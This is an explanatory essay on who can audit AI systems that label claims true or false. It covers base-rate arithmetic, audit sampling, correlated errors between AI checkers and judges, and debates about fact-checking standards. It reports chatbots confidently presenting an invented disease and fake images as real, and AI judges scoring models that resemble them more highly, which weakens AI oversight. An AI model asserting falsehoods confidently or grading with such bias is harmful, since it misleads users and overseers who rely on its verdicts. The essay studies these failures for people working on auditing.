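# Who audits an AI system that decides which claims are true at scale

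## What it means for an AI system to label claims true or false

Truth-labelling is the practice of judging a claim true, false or misleading in a way that decides what people see or what an AI model learns. Journalists have long done this by hand, and AI systems now do it in bulk. Google places an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, above most of its search results. *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, cites Google's figure of 2.5 billion monthly users for these summaries. People on social networks ask chatbots whether a post is true. Developers of language models run automatic filters over web text and train on what the filters let through. All of these systems make mistakes. The usual way to find out how many is an audit, in which someone with access to enough of a system's verdicts compares them with a standard.

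The same mistake can have different effects in different places, as one invented disease shows. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no reviewer has checked) about "bixonimania", a supposed discoloration of the eyelids from screen light, to see whether language models would take it up. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she had left plenty of clues. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the funders include the Sideshow Bob Foundation, and the methods section admits that the whole paper is made up.

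By April 2024, AI search tools were presenting the invented disease as real. Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Bing search engine, called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said it was caused by too much blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which relays a report in *Nature*. A reader with sore eyes who gets such an answer has a plausible explanation and no reason to doubt it. A dermatologist would notice the error, if one happened to ask. Microsoft and Google can log the question and the reply, but the log doesn't show that the reply is false.

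Suppose someone shares one of the preprints on a social network, and another user asks a chatbot whether bixonimania is a real disease. A "yes" misleads everyone who reads the thread, and the person who shared the preprint has no reason to complain. But if a doctor posts that bixonimania is a hoax and the platform labels the post false, the doctor sees the label and objects.

The public cannot see what a training-data filter accepts or rejects. A later model may learn the disease as fact if the filter passes the preprints, and the author of an accurate page about eyelid disorders never hears about it if the filter drops the page. Osmanovic Thunström concluded from the chatbots' answers that no filter had stopped her preprints, but she did not examine a filter, and live web search could also explain the answers. Futurism reported that Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated an invented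 ranking of hot-dog-eating technology journalists less than 24 hours after the BBC reporter Thomas Germain posted it on his own site, which is too soon for retraining. Users usually cannot tell whether a model learned an answer in training or just fetched it from the web.

### From a claim to a consequence

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides the work into claim detection, evidence retrieval, a verdict and a written justification. A deployed system then shows, labels, demotes or deletes the claim, or drops the document containing it from a training set. A failure at any step can produce the same wrong verdict, so an auditor who sees only verdicts can count the errors but can't tell which step to fix.

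The system must identify a claim before labelling it, and this takes judgement. A falsehood that the system does not recognise as a checkable claim gets no verdict. The system can also mistake one claim for another. Full Fact built a tool that matches new sentences to claims its staff have already checked. Its *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) reports that the first matching method often confused different people or places. A sentence about one politician could then get the verdict on a claim about another.

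Retrieval systems assume their evidence documents are factual, as *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) notes, so they inherit any errors in them. This trust helped the bixonimania hoax when a peer-reviewed journal published an article that cited a hoax preprint and described the disease as an emerging condition. For *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), the charity Full Fact ran stills from misleading videos through Google's image search. For at least ten clips, the AI Overview missed the fakery or gave false information about the picture. One overview placed a crowd on Dover Beach in England, though the footage appears to come from Goa. A Google spokesperson attributed the errors to bad evidence from the visual search results, which had paired the images with false captions, and not to the overviews. Full Fact replied that the overviews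 were spreading the false claims either way.

A system can weigh good evidence badly or give a verdict when it should withhold one. Research systems usually allow a third answer besides "supported" and "refuted" for claims with insufficient evidence. Consumer chatbots, however, have become less likely to decline to answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in August 2024 and again a year later. The Decoder reported that the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero, while the share of responses with false information rose from 18 to 35 percent. Between the tests, the chatbots had gained live web search, which exposed them to falsehoods planted online.

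The action a system takes after judging a claim determines how much harm a wrong verdict does and who learns of it. The author and every reader can see a label. If the system instead ranks a post lower in the feed, its author may notice only that fewer people respond. Outsiders can't see when a claim is removed from a training set.

### Four outcomes and a yardstick

When a claim is plainly true or plainly false, the system is correct if it labels a false claim false or lets a true claim stand. It can also make two kinds of error. A false positive is a true claim labelled false, like the doctor's post. A false negative is a false claim labelled true or left unlabelled, like the disease in Copilot's answer. Complaints overrepresent false positives, because the author of a true post has a motive to protest, while the reader of a false one seldom knows that anything is wrong.

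The base rate is the share of judged claims that are false. Precision is the share of claims labelled false that are actually false. Precision depends on both the base rate and the quality of the system. When almost all the claims are true, a system that rarely mislabels true claims can still mislabel more of them than it catches false ones.

An auditor scores an AI system's verdicts against reference labels, the answers treated as correct, which people usually set. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its public benchmark, the charity prepared benchmark answers to 22 questions, put the questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the responses by hand. Several chatbots gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom where the rules differ among its four nations. Whether such an answer counts as false or merely incomplete depends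 on how detailed the benchmark answer is, and another team could reasonably require less detail.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor first needs a standard, which for truth-labelling means a set of reference labels and a rule for disputed cases. AI auditing as a whole has not settled on a standard. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists the lack of clear standards for an effective audit among the field's known problems.

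The auditor must also see the verdicts that the public sees. In a trial, Full Fact (2026) found 39 major chatbot errors in five months, but its staff had sent their questions through an API, a channel meant for software developers. OpenAI objected that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims on a retest. Full Fact could not settle the point because it cannot tell which version people get in the apps, though the companies can. Fact-checkers who work with social networks have a similar problem. *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026) summarises research by Botan which found that the platforms hold the relevant data and that fact-checkers get only limited access to it.

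How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to audit other models, and varied the size of the auditing network, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model's internals it could see. When the task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, more queries and a larger network helped more than seeing the internals. Seeing the internals was decisive when the task was to catch a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another. A fact-checking system's error rate is also an average, so outsiders who can make many queries could probably estimate it without seeing the internals. They would have a much harder time catching an operator that gives auditors doctored answers. Both conclusions are extrapolations, since the results come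 from small classifiers that the researchers built for the purpose and not from a fact-checking system.

An auditor's independence from the operator depends partly on money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and audit work. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) would have a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor instead of the company, because non-disclosure agreements and competition for business can compromise auditors the company hires.

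An auditor can find errors in an AI system and still lack the power to force a change. After Full Fact published its fact-checks, it questioned the chatbots again. Many answers improved, some by citing the new articles. But two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real, and the charity could not make Google correct them.

No candidate for the job has everything it requires:

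- The operator, meaning the company that runs the system, can see every verdict and change any of them, though *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of audits under European Union law, doubts that companies will go looking for all their own failures.
- An affected person, such as the author of a wrongly labelled post, may know the truth of one claim better than anyone and sees nothing of the rest.
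- Outside researchers can set a standard and measure error rates, as far as their access allows.
- Another AI system can keep pace with the first, but it is no help where the two make correlated errors, that is, mistakes on the same claims. In Full Fact's trial Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted the same fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window.
- A court or regulator can order a correction, once somebody has brought the error to its attention.

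### How machines came to give the verdict

Search engines judged pages largely by links, which measure popularity. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Google researchers Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) proposed also scoring pages on whether their facts were correct. Sixteen programs extracted simple statements from web pages, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The difficulty was circularity, since a source is accurate if its facts are correct, and a fact is probably correct if accurate sources state it.

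The researchers estimated the accuracy of sources and the truth of facts in turn, using each to update the other. In the basic model, a source with accuracy *A* gives the true value of a fact with probability *A*, and each of *n* possible false values with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. The procedure starts by assuming the same accuracy for every source, such as 80 percent, and calculates the most probable value of each fact. It then rescores each source by the average probability of the facts it states, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. The team applied a fuller version to 2.8 billion extracted facts and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages.

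The researchers needed the fuller model because the extraction programs made far more errors than the pages did. In their example, four of eight pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two do not mention it. Five programs of uneven quality read the pages and return "USA" twelve times and "Kenya" twelve times. Simply counting these results produces a tie and penalizes an accurate page for a claim it never made. The fuller model estimates each program's reliability separately from each page's. It has no similar correction for copying, so many pages that repeat one another's mistake look like independent agreement. The researchers called detecting copying across billions of sources an open problem.

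ClaimBuster, which Hassan and colleagues released in 2017, was the first end-to-end fact-checking system, according to *REMOD* (2021). It monitored television captions, Twitter accounts and selected websites, and scored every sentence on whether it was worth checking. It then looked for matching fact-checks, and queried Google and the answer engine Wolfram Alpha for more evidence. The Duke Reporters' Lab used it to e-mail fact-checkers a daily list of the top claims, as its developers recount in *Gradient-Based Adversarial Training on Transformer Networks for Detecting Check-Worthy Factual Claims* (2020). *Automated Fact Checking in the News Room* (2019) notes that neither ClaimBuster nor Live, an early Full Fact tool, could check a claim that nobody had checked before.

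Full Fact deliberately limits its AI tools to finding claims for people to check. The tools process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday, from newspapers, broadcasts, social media and parliamentary records, and more than 40 organisations in 30 countries use them. The software discards predictions and other uncheckable statements, which by Full Fact's estimate cuts hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands. It also alerts staff when someone repeats a claim they have already dealt with. People do the research and write the verdicts. The charity's AI team wrote in February 2025 that it never asks a model "Is this claim true?", because no model could answer that reliably.

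During the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, social media users asked a chatbot to verify what they were seeing and encountered more falsehoods, according to *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025), an AFP report in The Star. Language models were now doing the verification that earlier tools had left to people.

Meanwhile Meta, the largest social media company, was cutting back its human checks. Under its programme, outside fact-checkers chose claims circulating on its platforms, researched them and rated them, and Meta showed the posts they found false to fewer people, according to PolitiFact. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States and rely on Community Notes, short corrections that users write and rate. PBS reported that Meta argued expert fact-checkers had their own biases.

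Community Notes, Meta's replacement for fact-checking, covers different posts. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found a note on 3.0 percent of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5 percent for X's older notes programme. Meta answered that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with notes as it did under its old fact-checking programme. Both can be true, because the 3 percent measures overlap with one bureau's choices, not the total volume of corrections.

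In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, as a step towards ending professional fact-checking there too. The next day its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. One reason, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), was that notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

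## What arithmetic shows about errors and audits at scale

Suppose an AI system judges a million claims, of which 5 percent are false. It catches 90 percent of the false claims and clears 95 percent of the true ones. It therefore flags 45,000 of the 50,000 false claims and 47,500 of the 950,000 true ones. Of the 92,500 claims it flags as false, only about 49 percent are false.

If half of the million claims are false, the same system flags 450,000 false claims and 25,000 true ones, and its precision is about 95 percent. With *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of false claims the system catches and *c* for the share of true claims it clears:

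precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*))

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, doesn't show this difference. It is 94.75 percent in the first case and 92.5 percent in the second, so it is higher where most of the flags are wrong. A program that called every claim true would score 95 percent in the first case without catching any false ones. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader also knows what share of the claims were false. A developer who tests on an evenly split set and then deploys on a feed where 5 percent of claims are false will see precision fall from 95 percent to 49 percent. To reach 90 percent precision on that feed while still catching 90 percent of the false claims, the system would have to clear about 99.5 percent of the true ones.

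Meta's moderation figures have the same structure, though they concern posts that break its rules, not false claims. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and the company wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of them, but about one removal in ten was a mistake. The first rate divides the mistakes by everything posted, and the second divides them by everything removed. An error rate of 0.1 percent on 100 billion posts would be 100 million mistakes. At the end of the first half of 2026, precision, the share of removals that were correct, was about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

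### Choosing the threshold

Many systems give each claim a score and flag claims that score above a threshold the operator chooses. A higher threshold flags fewer true claims but also misses more false ones. The middle row of the table shows the system described above, with 5 percent of a million claims false. The other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same system at other thresholds.

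| Threshold | False claims caught | True claims cleared | False claims missed | True claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 99% | 15,000 | 9,500 | 79% |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 5,000 | 47,500 | 49% |
| Low | 98% | 85% | 1,000 | 142,500 | 26% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the high one flags 38,000 fewer true claims but misses 10,000 more false ones. Whether that is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is false, *A* the harm of flagging a true claim and *B* the harm of missing a false one. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*A* from flagging a claim and *pB* from leaving it alone, so flagging is better when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *B*). Someone who thinks a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative should flag only claims that are more than 80 percent likely to be false. Someone who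 thinks a false negative is four times as bad should flag anything above 20 percent. Better evidence can improve the estimate of *p*, but it can't settle how *A* compares with *B*. Neither can complaints, because they overrepresent false positives.

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that accepting any hypothesis requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. A fact-checking system could do this by showing readers "70 percent likely to be false". But a filter has to keep or drop each document, so whoever runs it has to choose a threshold.

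People who work on moderation say much the same. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a study of cheap moderation models, calls the right threshold "a contested value judgment, not an engineering constant". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced in January 2025 that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. He called this a trade-off because the filters would catch less bad content.

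Kaivanto and Steel (2019) argue that nobody can set a threshold sensibly without the base rate. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026), a study of hate-speech filters, for example, treats missed hate speech as the more serious error, so it allows the filter to miss at most 5 percent of hateful posts and to flag at most 10 percent of harmless ones. Within those limits, it chooses the thresholds that send the fewest posts to human reviewers. But if 1 percent of a million posts are hateful, the limits permit 500 missed posts and 99,000 wrong flags. That is almost 200 wrong flags for every miss, a ratio that someone who accepts the two percentages might reject.

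### How many verdicts to check

An auditor who wants to know a system's error rate can draw verdicts at random and have people check them. The standard formula for the number needed is

*n* = *z*² *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the expected error rate, *d* is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95 percent confidence. Estimating an error rate of 1 percent to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 verdicts, of which about 95 will be wrong. Halving the margin quadruples the work, to about 38,000. The total number of verdicts hardly matters. A sample of 9,500 serves about as well for a billion verdicts as for a million, which is why an outside group can audit a very large system if it can draw a random sample.

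The formula assumes the checkers are right. If they mistakenly reject 1 percent of correct verdicts, a true error rate of 1 percent will look like about 2 percent, and a bigger sample will only make the auditor more confident in the wrong number. Checking is hard even for professionals. Three fact-checkers hired to rate 188 posts agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time, according to research described in *Fact-check?* (2026). When Meta audits its own removals, two people may review an item and a third breaks ties, according to the company's *Precision* (2025).

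The source of a sample also limits which errors an audit can find. Meta draws this sample from content it has already acted on, so it can reveal wrong removals but not the rule-breaking posts that Meta's systems missed. In the example of a million claims, the 5,000 missed falsehoods are among the 907,500 claims the system cleared. An auditor who checks only flagged claims would find none of them, and a random sample of 9,500 cleared claims would contain only about 52.

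Rare topics and small languages need separate samples. Suppose one verdict in a thousand concerns claims in Maltese. A random sample of 9,500 will contain about nine or ten of these, too few to distinguish a good system from a bad one. Even if 40 percent of the Maltese verdicts are wrong, they add only 0.04 points to the overall error rate, well within the 0.2-point margin. A separate sample of about 320 Maltese verdicts would be enough to measure an error rate near 30 percent to within five points, but the auditor needs checkers who read Maltese.

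A model's error rate can differ greatly between languages. *FactNet* (2026) tested models on 2,000 facts, divided equally among three tiers of languages. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave false answers to 22.4 percent of the questions it answered in the first tier, 35.7 percent in the second and 44.1 percent in the third. Its overall rate was 34.1 percent because the tiers had equal weight. If 90 percent of real questions came from the first tier and 5 percent from each of the others, the overall rate would be about 24 percent, and users in the third tier would get false answers at almost twice that rate.

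### When one AI checks another

Thousands of human checks are expensive, so an operator may ask a second AI system to audit the first. Suppose the first system errs on 10 percent of claims, and somebody corrects every error the auditor catches. Then 1 percent of claims remain wrong if the auditor misses 10 percent of the errors, and 6 percent remain wrong if it misses 60 percent.

Surprisingly, both auditors can be equally accurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept, and it works for any two sets of errors:

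share both get wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. When both error rates are 10 percent, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. Independent errors (*ρ* = 0) leave 1 percent of claims wrong, and a correlation of about 0.56 leaves 6 percent. Testing the auditor on its own doesn't show which case applies.

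The auditor also objects to correct verdicts. If there are only two labels and the auditor has the same error rate as the system it checks, the auditor is wrong in half of their disagreements. A less accurate auditor is wrong in more than half. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) paired each of three language models with a smaller model trained to judge whether a passage supports a claim. A cautious rule for combining their verdicts on scientific claims fixed 11 to 77 of each language model's wrong verdicts but overrode 133 to 178 correct ones.

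*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face it was 42 percent, against 13 percent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

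The 60 percent from Helm and the 60 percent in the auditing example are different quantities. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, while an audit also depends on how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. They also tested models as judges, and found that using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

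*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity between models in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will often agree even if their errors are unrelated. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, then divides the result by its maximum possible value. Nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model above a larger Llama model from Meta, although the Llama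 model had answered more of the questions correctly in multiple-choice form. This bias is a problem for anyone who uses an AI grader, for instance to score AI Overviews.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Both 2025 studies use multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. The results of *HalluScore* (2026), a test of factual errors, are more mixed. Related models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI shared 62 to 67 percent of their errors, but stronger models such as GPT-5 made fewer errors, and those errors were more distinctive.

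Gorbett and colleagues come closest to measuring what an AI auditor would miss. They had pairs drawn from 15 open models judge the same claims, and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. On average, the two verdicts differed on only 39 to 43 percent of the errors made by the more accurate one, so comparing them missed about 60 percent, much as in the worse of the two auditing examples. However, the researchers switched reasoning off, and models that reason before answering might do better.

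Choosing an auditor from a different developer helped little. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other type, that share rose slightly. This is because part of the overlap in the formula comes from the error rates themselves, so a more accurate auditor can help more than an unrelated one.

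Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without reference labels, that two models share some errors. They gave both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, each has made an error. On three datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted when answering directly were false, but these contradictions could prove only 2 to 11 percent. The test misses errors where both models consistently get the same fact backwards.

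### Larger panels

Adding auditors helps less when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the reference label. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this is 2.2. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time. People also disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

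In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but voting could not identify which one. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and every model failed on the same 5.2 percent of problems in a mathematics benchmark. The rate predicted from pairwise correlations was only about 2 percent. Chen proved that two groups of models can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their models fail at once, so an auditor has to measure the rate of shared failure directly.

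The best evidence in favour of panels comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). Four models from different developers almost never gave the same wrong answer to a competition mathematics problem, because there are countless possible wrong answers. On a set of questions with up to ten options, all four chose the same wrong answer 14.3 percent of the time. Truth-labelling is worse, because when the only labels are "true" and "false", two systems that are both wrong about a claim always agree.

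Models can also share errors because they share a set-up. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four AI systems searched company filings for numerical limits in loan agreements. When all four reported that a filing contained none, they were wrong about 5 percent of the time, or 1 percent under a narrower definition. The paper estimated the error rate by having outside models read a sample of 420 filings in full. The errors came from rules common to all four systems, such as which passages they received and which kinds of clause the prompt told them to record, so replacing one of the models would not have fixed the problem.

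### One labeller everywhere

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modeled it with two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a more accurate ranking from a vendor that supplies both firms. The firms hire in random order. If both use the vendor, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, without an independent opinion about who is best. They proved that, under certain conditions, both firms will rationally choose the vendor even though they would make better hires on average with their own evaluators.

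The damage from monoculture may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. The value of a second opinion carries over to truth-labelling, but the analogy is imperfect because two platforms can label the same claim, while two firms can't hire the same person.

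Suppose three platforms share a labeller that errs on 5 percent of a million claims. The same 50,000 claims are wrong on all three, so comparing the platforms reveals none of these errors. Now suppose each platform has its own labeller, with independent errors on 10 percent of claims. Each platform is wrong twice as often, but all three are wrong together on only 1,000 claims. They disagree on 270,000, and each disagreement means at least one of them is wrong. However, someone has to settle these disagreements, and until then readers see more errors than they would with the shared labeller.

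Real models are not independent, so separate labellers would expose fewer errors than this. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen at random. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere were presumably unsuitable, so not every shared rejection was a mistake.

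A shared system can also fail everywhere at once. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. Comparison with earlier figures can reveal a sudden jump like that, but not mistakes a labeller has made on the same claims since its launch. Later models trained on its labels may learn those mistakes.

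## Arguments over who may set the standard of truth

Every error rate in an audit depends on the reference labels, which somebody has to choose. Choosing them is easy for a claim about the date of an election but much harder for claims about crime, wages or immigration, where people who have read the same evidence still disagree. Critics raised this problem with professional fact-checkers before they raised it with AI developers.

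### The dispute over fact-checking

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Uscinski and Butler accused American fact-checkers of assuming that facts are unambiguous and not open to genuine political debate. On that assumption, a politician who contradicts the checker's facts must be lying.

One complaint was that fact-checkers pick claims without any system, so a tally of their ratings can make a politician look more or less honest than he is. PolitiFact did not claim to take a fair sample. Its founder, Bill Adair, told journalism students in 2011 that its staff were journalists and not social scientists, according to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*. He had also said that they check a politician or talk-show host when they think that person is wrong.

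Another complaint was that fact-checkers lump claims together. If a politician makes five claims in one statement and the checker rates the whole "half true", readers may think each claim is half true, when some are true and others false. *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks* (Nieminen and Sankari, 2021) examined a random sample of 858 checks from 2007 to 2019. In 33 percent, PolitiFact had given a single rating to several claims. In 11 percent, it had rated something the researchers considered uncheckable, such as a prediction or a vague statement. Otherwise PolitiFact did well, and every check rested on evidence and listed its sources. The two researchers agreed closely about which statements contained several claims but less about what was uncheckable, and sometimes both rejected a claim for different reasons.

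Splitting statements into separate claims doesn't settle disputes over context. Uscinski and Butler accepted that a checker sometimes has to combine claims to put them in context, but argued that the right context is itself politically disputed. In an example from Ballotpedia, a senator said that a majority of Americans were conservative, and a poll put the figure at 40 percent, ahead of moderates at 35 and liberals at 21. PolitiFact rated the claim "mostly true" and later "half true". Brooks Jackson of FactCheck.org, which uses no rating scale, would have called it false and added that conservatives were the largest group. PolitiFact and Jackson had the same poll but disagreed about how much credit to give the senator for being partly right.

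Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler's own selection was biased because they had taken examples from organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently. On the choice of claims, she argued, in Nieminen and Sankari's summary, that fact-checks are meant to inform people about particular claims, not to show who lies most. Her paper also presents a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain this agreement as easily as shared access to the truth. He added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or disputed causes.

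Uscinski is right that agreement alone can't prove accuracy. But anyone who suspects bias can read the evidence PolitiFact publishes and look for mistakes. Graves (2017), who watched fact-checkers at work, takes a middle position in *Anatomy of a fact check*. He argues that they rely more on whether the evidence fits together than on comparing a claim directly with reality. This is a reasonable way to judge an ambiguous claim, as long as the sources have not copied one another.

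### Which objections apply to machines

The objection about choosing claims is weaker against an AI system that can judge every post, but it still applies because users decide which posts to ask a chatbot about, and software that looks for checkable claims misses some. *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* reports that Peter Cunliffe-Jones, the founder of the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, proposes choosing claims by the harm they can cause. A machine could apply this rule to far more claims than a newsroom could, though somebody would still have to define harm.

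Lumping claims together is a bigger problem for machines. A training-data filter typically gives a single score to a whole document, which may contain hundreds of claims. Even when a system judges claims one by one, the auditor must decide whether to count errors by claim or by post. If every post contains five claims and the system gets exactly one of them wrong, its error rate is 20 percent per claim and 100 percent per post.

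The objection about disputed facts is the most serious. Newspapers with different politics can each employ their own fact-checkers, whereas a widely used model may give everyone the same verdict. Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than agreement among newsrooms, because models share many errors. And readers may not know how thoroughly a model has searched. A 2025 critique from AEI, an American think tank, objects to FactCheck.org's use of "no evidence" in a headline about a claim by President Trump, on the grounds that no human or AI can search all existing information. That complaint seems overdone, because "no evidence" ordinarily means only that a search found none. It is fairer against a chatbot that uses the phrase without showing where it searched.

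### Mill on infallibility

The best-known argument against letting anyone close a disputed question comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that people who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as absolute. If they are wrong, they have also removed the means of finding out. He considered the reply that governments must act on fallible judgement all the time, for instance when they levy taxes or go to war. He answered that it is reasonable to act on a belief that everyone has been free to refute but nobody has refuted, but not to assume the belief is true in order to stop people from refuting it.

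A label doesn't silence anyone if the claim stays visible. If a platform wrongly marks the doctor's post about bixonimania as false, readers can still see the post and the doctor can still argue. The platform has only added its own opinion, and Mill wanted people to answer opinions they thought were wrong. Some readers will defer to the label without thinking, but some readers defer to newspapers in the same way.

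This defence fails if the platform deletes the post, and it is weak if the platform ranks the post so low that hardly anyone sees it. It also fails for training data. Dropping a web page from a training set doesn't silence the author, since people can still read the page. But the remaining data contains less evidence that could show the filter was wrong, and a developer may use a model trained on that data to filter the next training set. Developers can reply that nobody has a right to a place in a training set and that every collection leaves something out. That answers a complaint about authors' rights, but Mill was also concerned with how a society finds its mistakes. A developer could preserve more of the evidence by keeping the disputed page and attaching a note to it, though the model might still learn the falsehood.

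### How a layperson can choose an expert

Most readers can't check a verdict on a medical or economic claim themselves, so they have to decide whom to trust. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman examined how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other without the knowledge to judge between them directly. He considered five kinds of evidence the layperson might use, all of which can be tried on an AI labeller.

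- **Argument.** A layperson may be unable to judge an expert's premises but can notice whether one expert answers the other's objections. This is a poor test of a language model, which can write a fluent rebuttal for either side. A bare label offers no argument at all.
- **Agreement of others.** Goldman pointed out that a hundred followers who repeat whatever their guru believes add nothing to the guru's word. Models that learned from the same web pages are not as bad as that, but they are far from independent.
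- **Credentials.** An AI system's nearest equivalents are benchmark scores and certificates. They are worth as much as the reference labels behind them, so the layperson now has to decide whether to trust whoever set those.
- **Interests.** A model has no salary to protect, but its operator has products to sell and governments to keep happy. A layperson should be more suspicious when a verdict concerns either.
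- **Track record.** Someone who can't follow the astronomy can still see whether an eclipse arrives when the astronomer predicted it.

Track record looks like the most useful test for an AI system that labels claims, because a busy one produces more verdicts in a day than a human expert does in a lifetime, and later events show whether some of them were right. But no single user sees enough verdicts to judge, and the operator may replace the model before anyone has assessed its record. Some disputes, such as what caused a recession, also can't be settled by waiting for a later event. A good record on election dates is only indirect evidence that a system is reliable on economics.

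### The "Truthful AI" proposal

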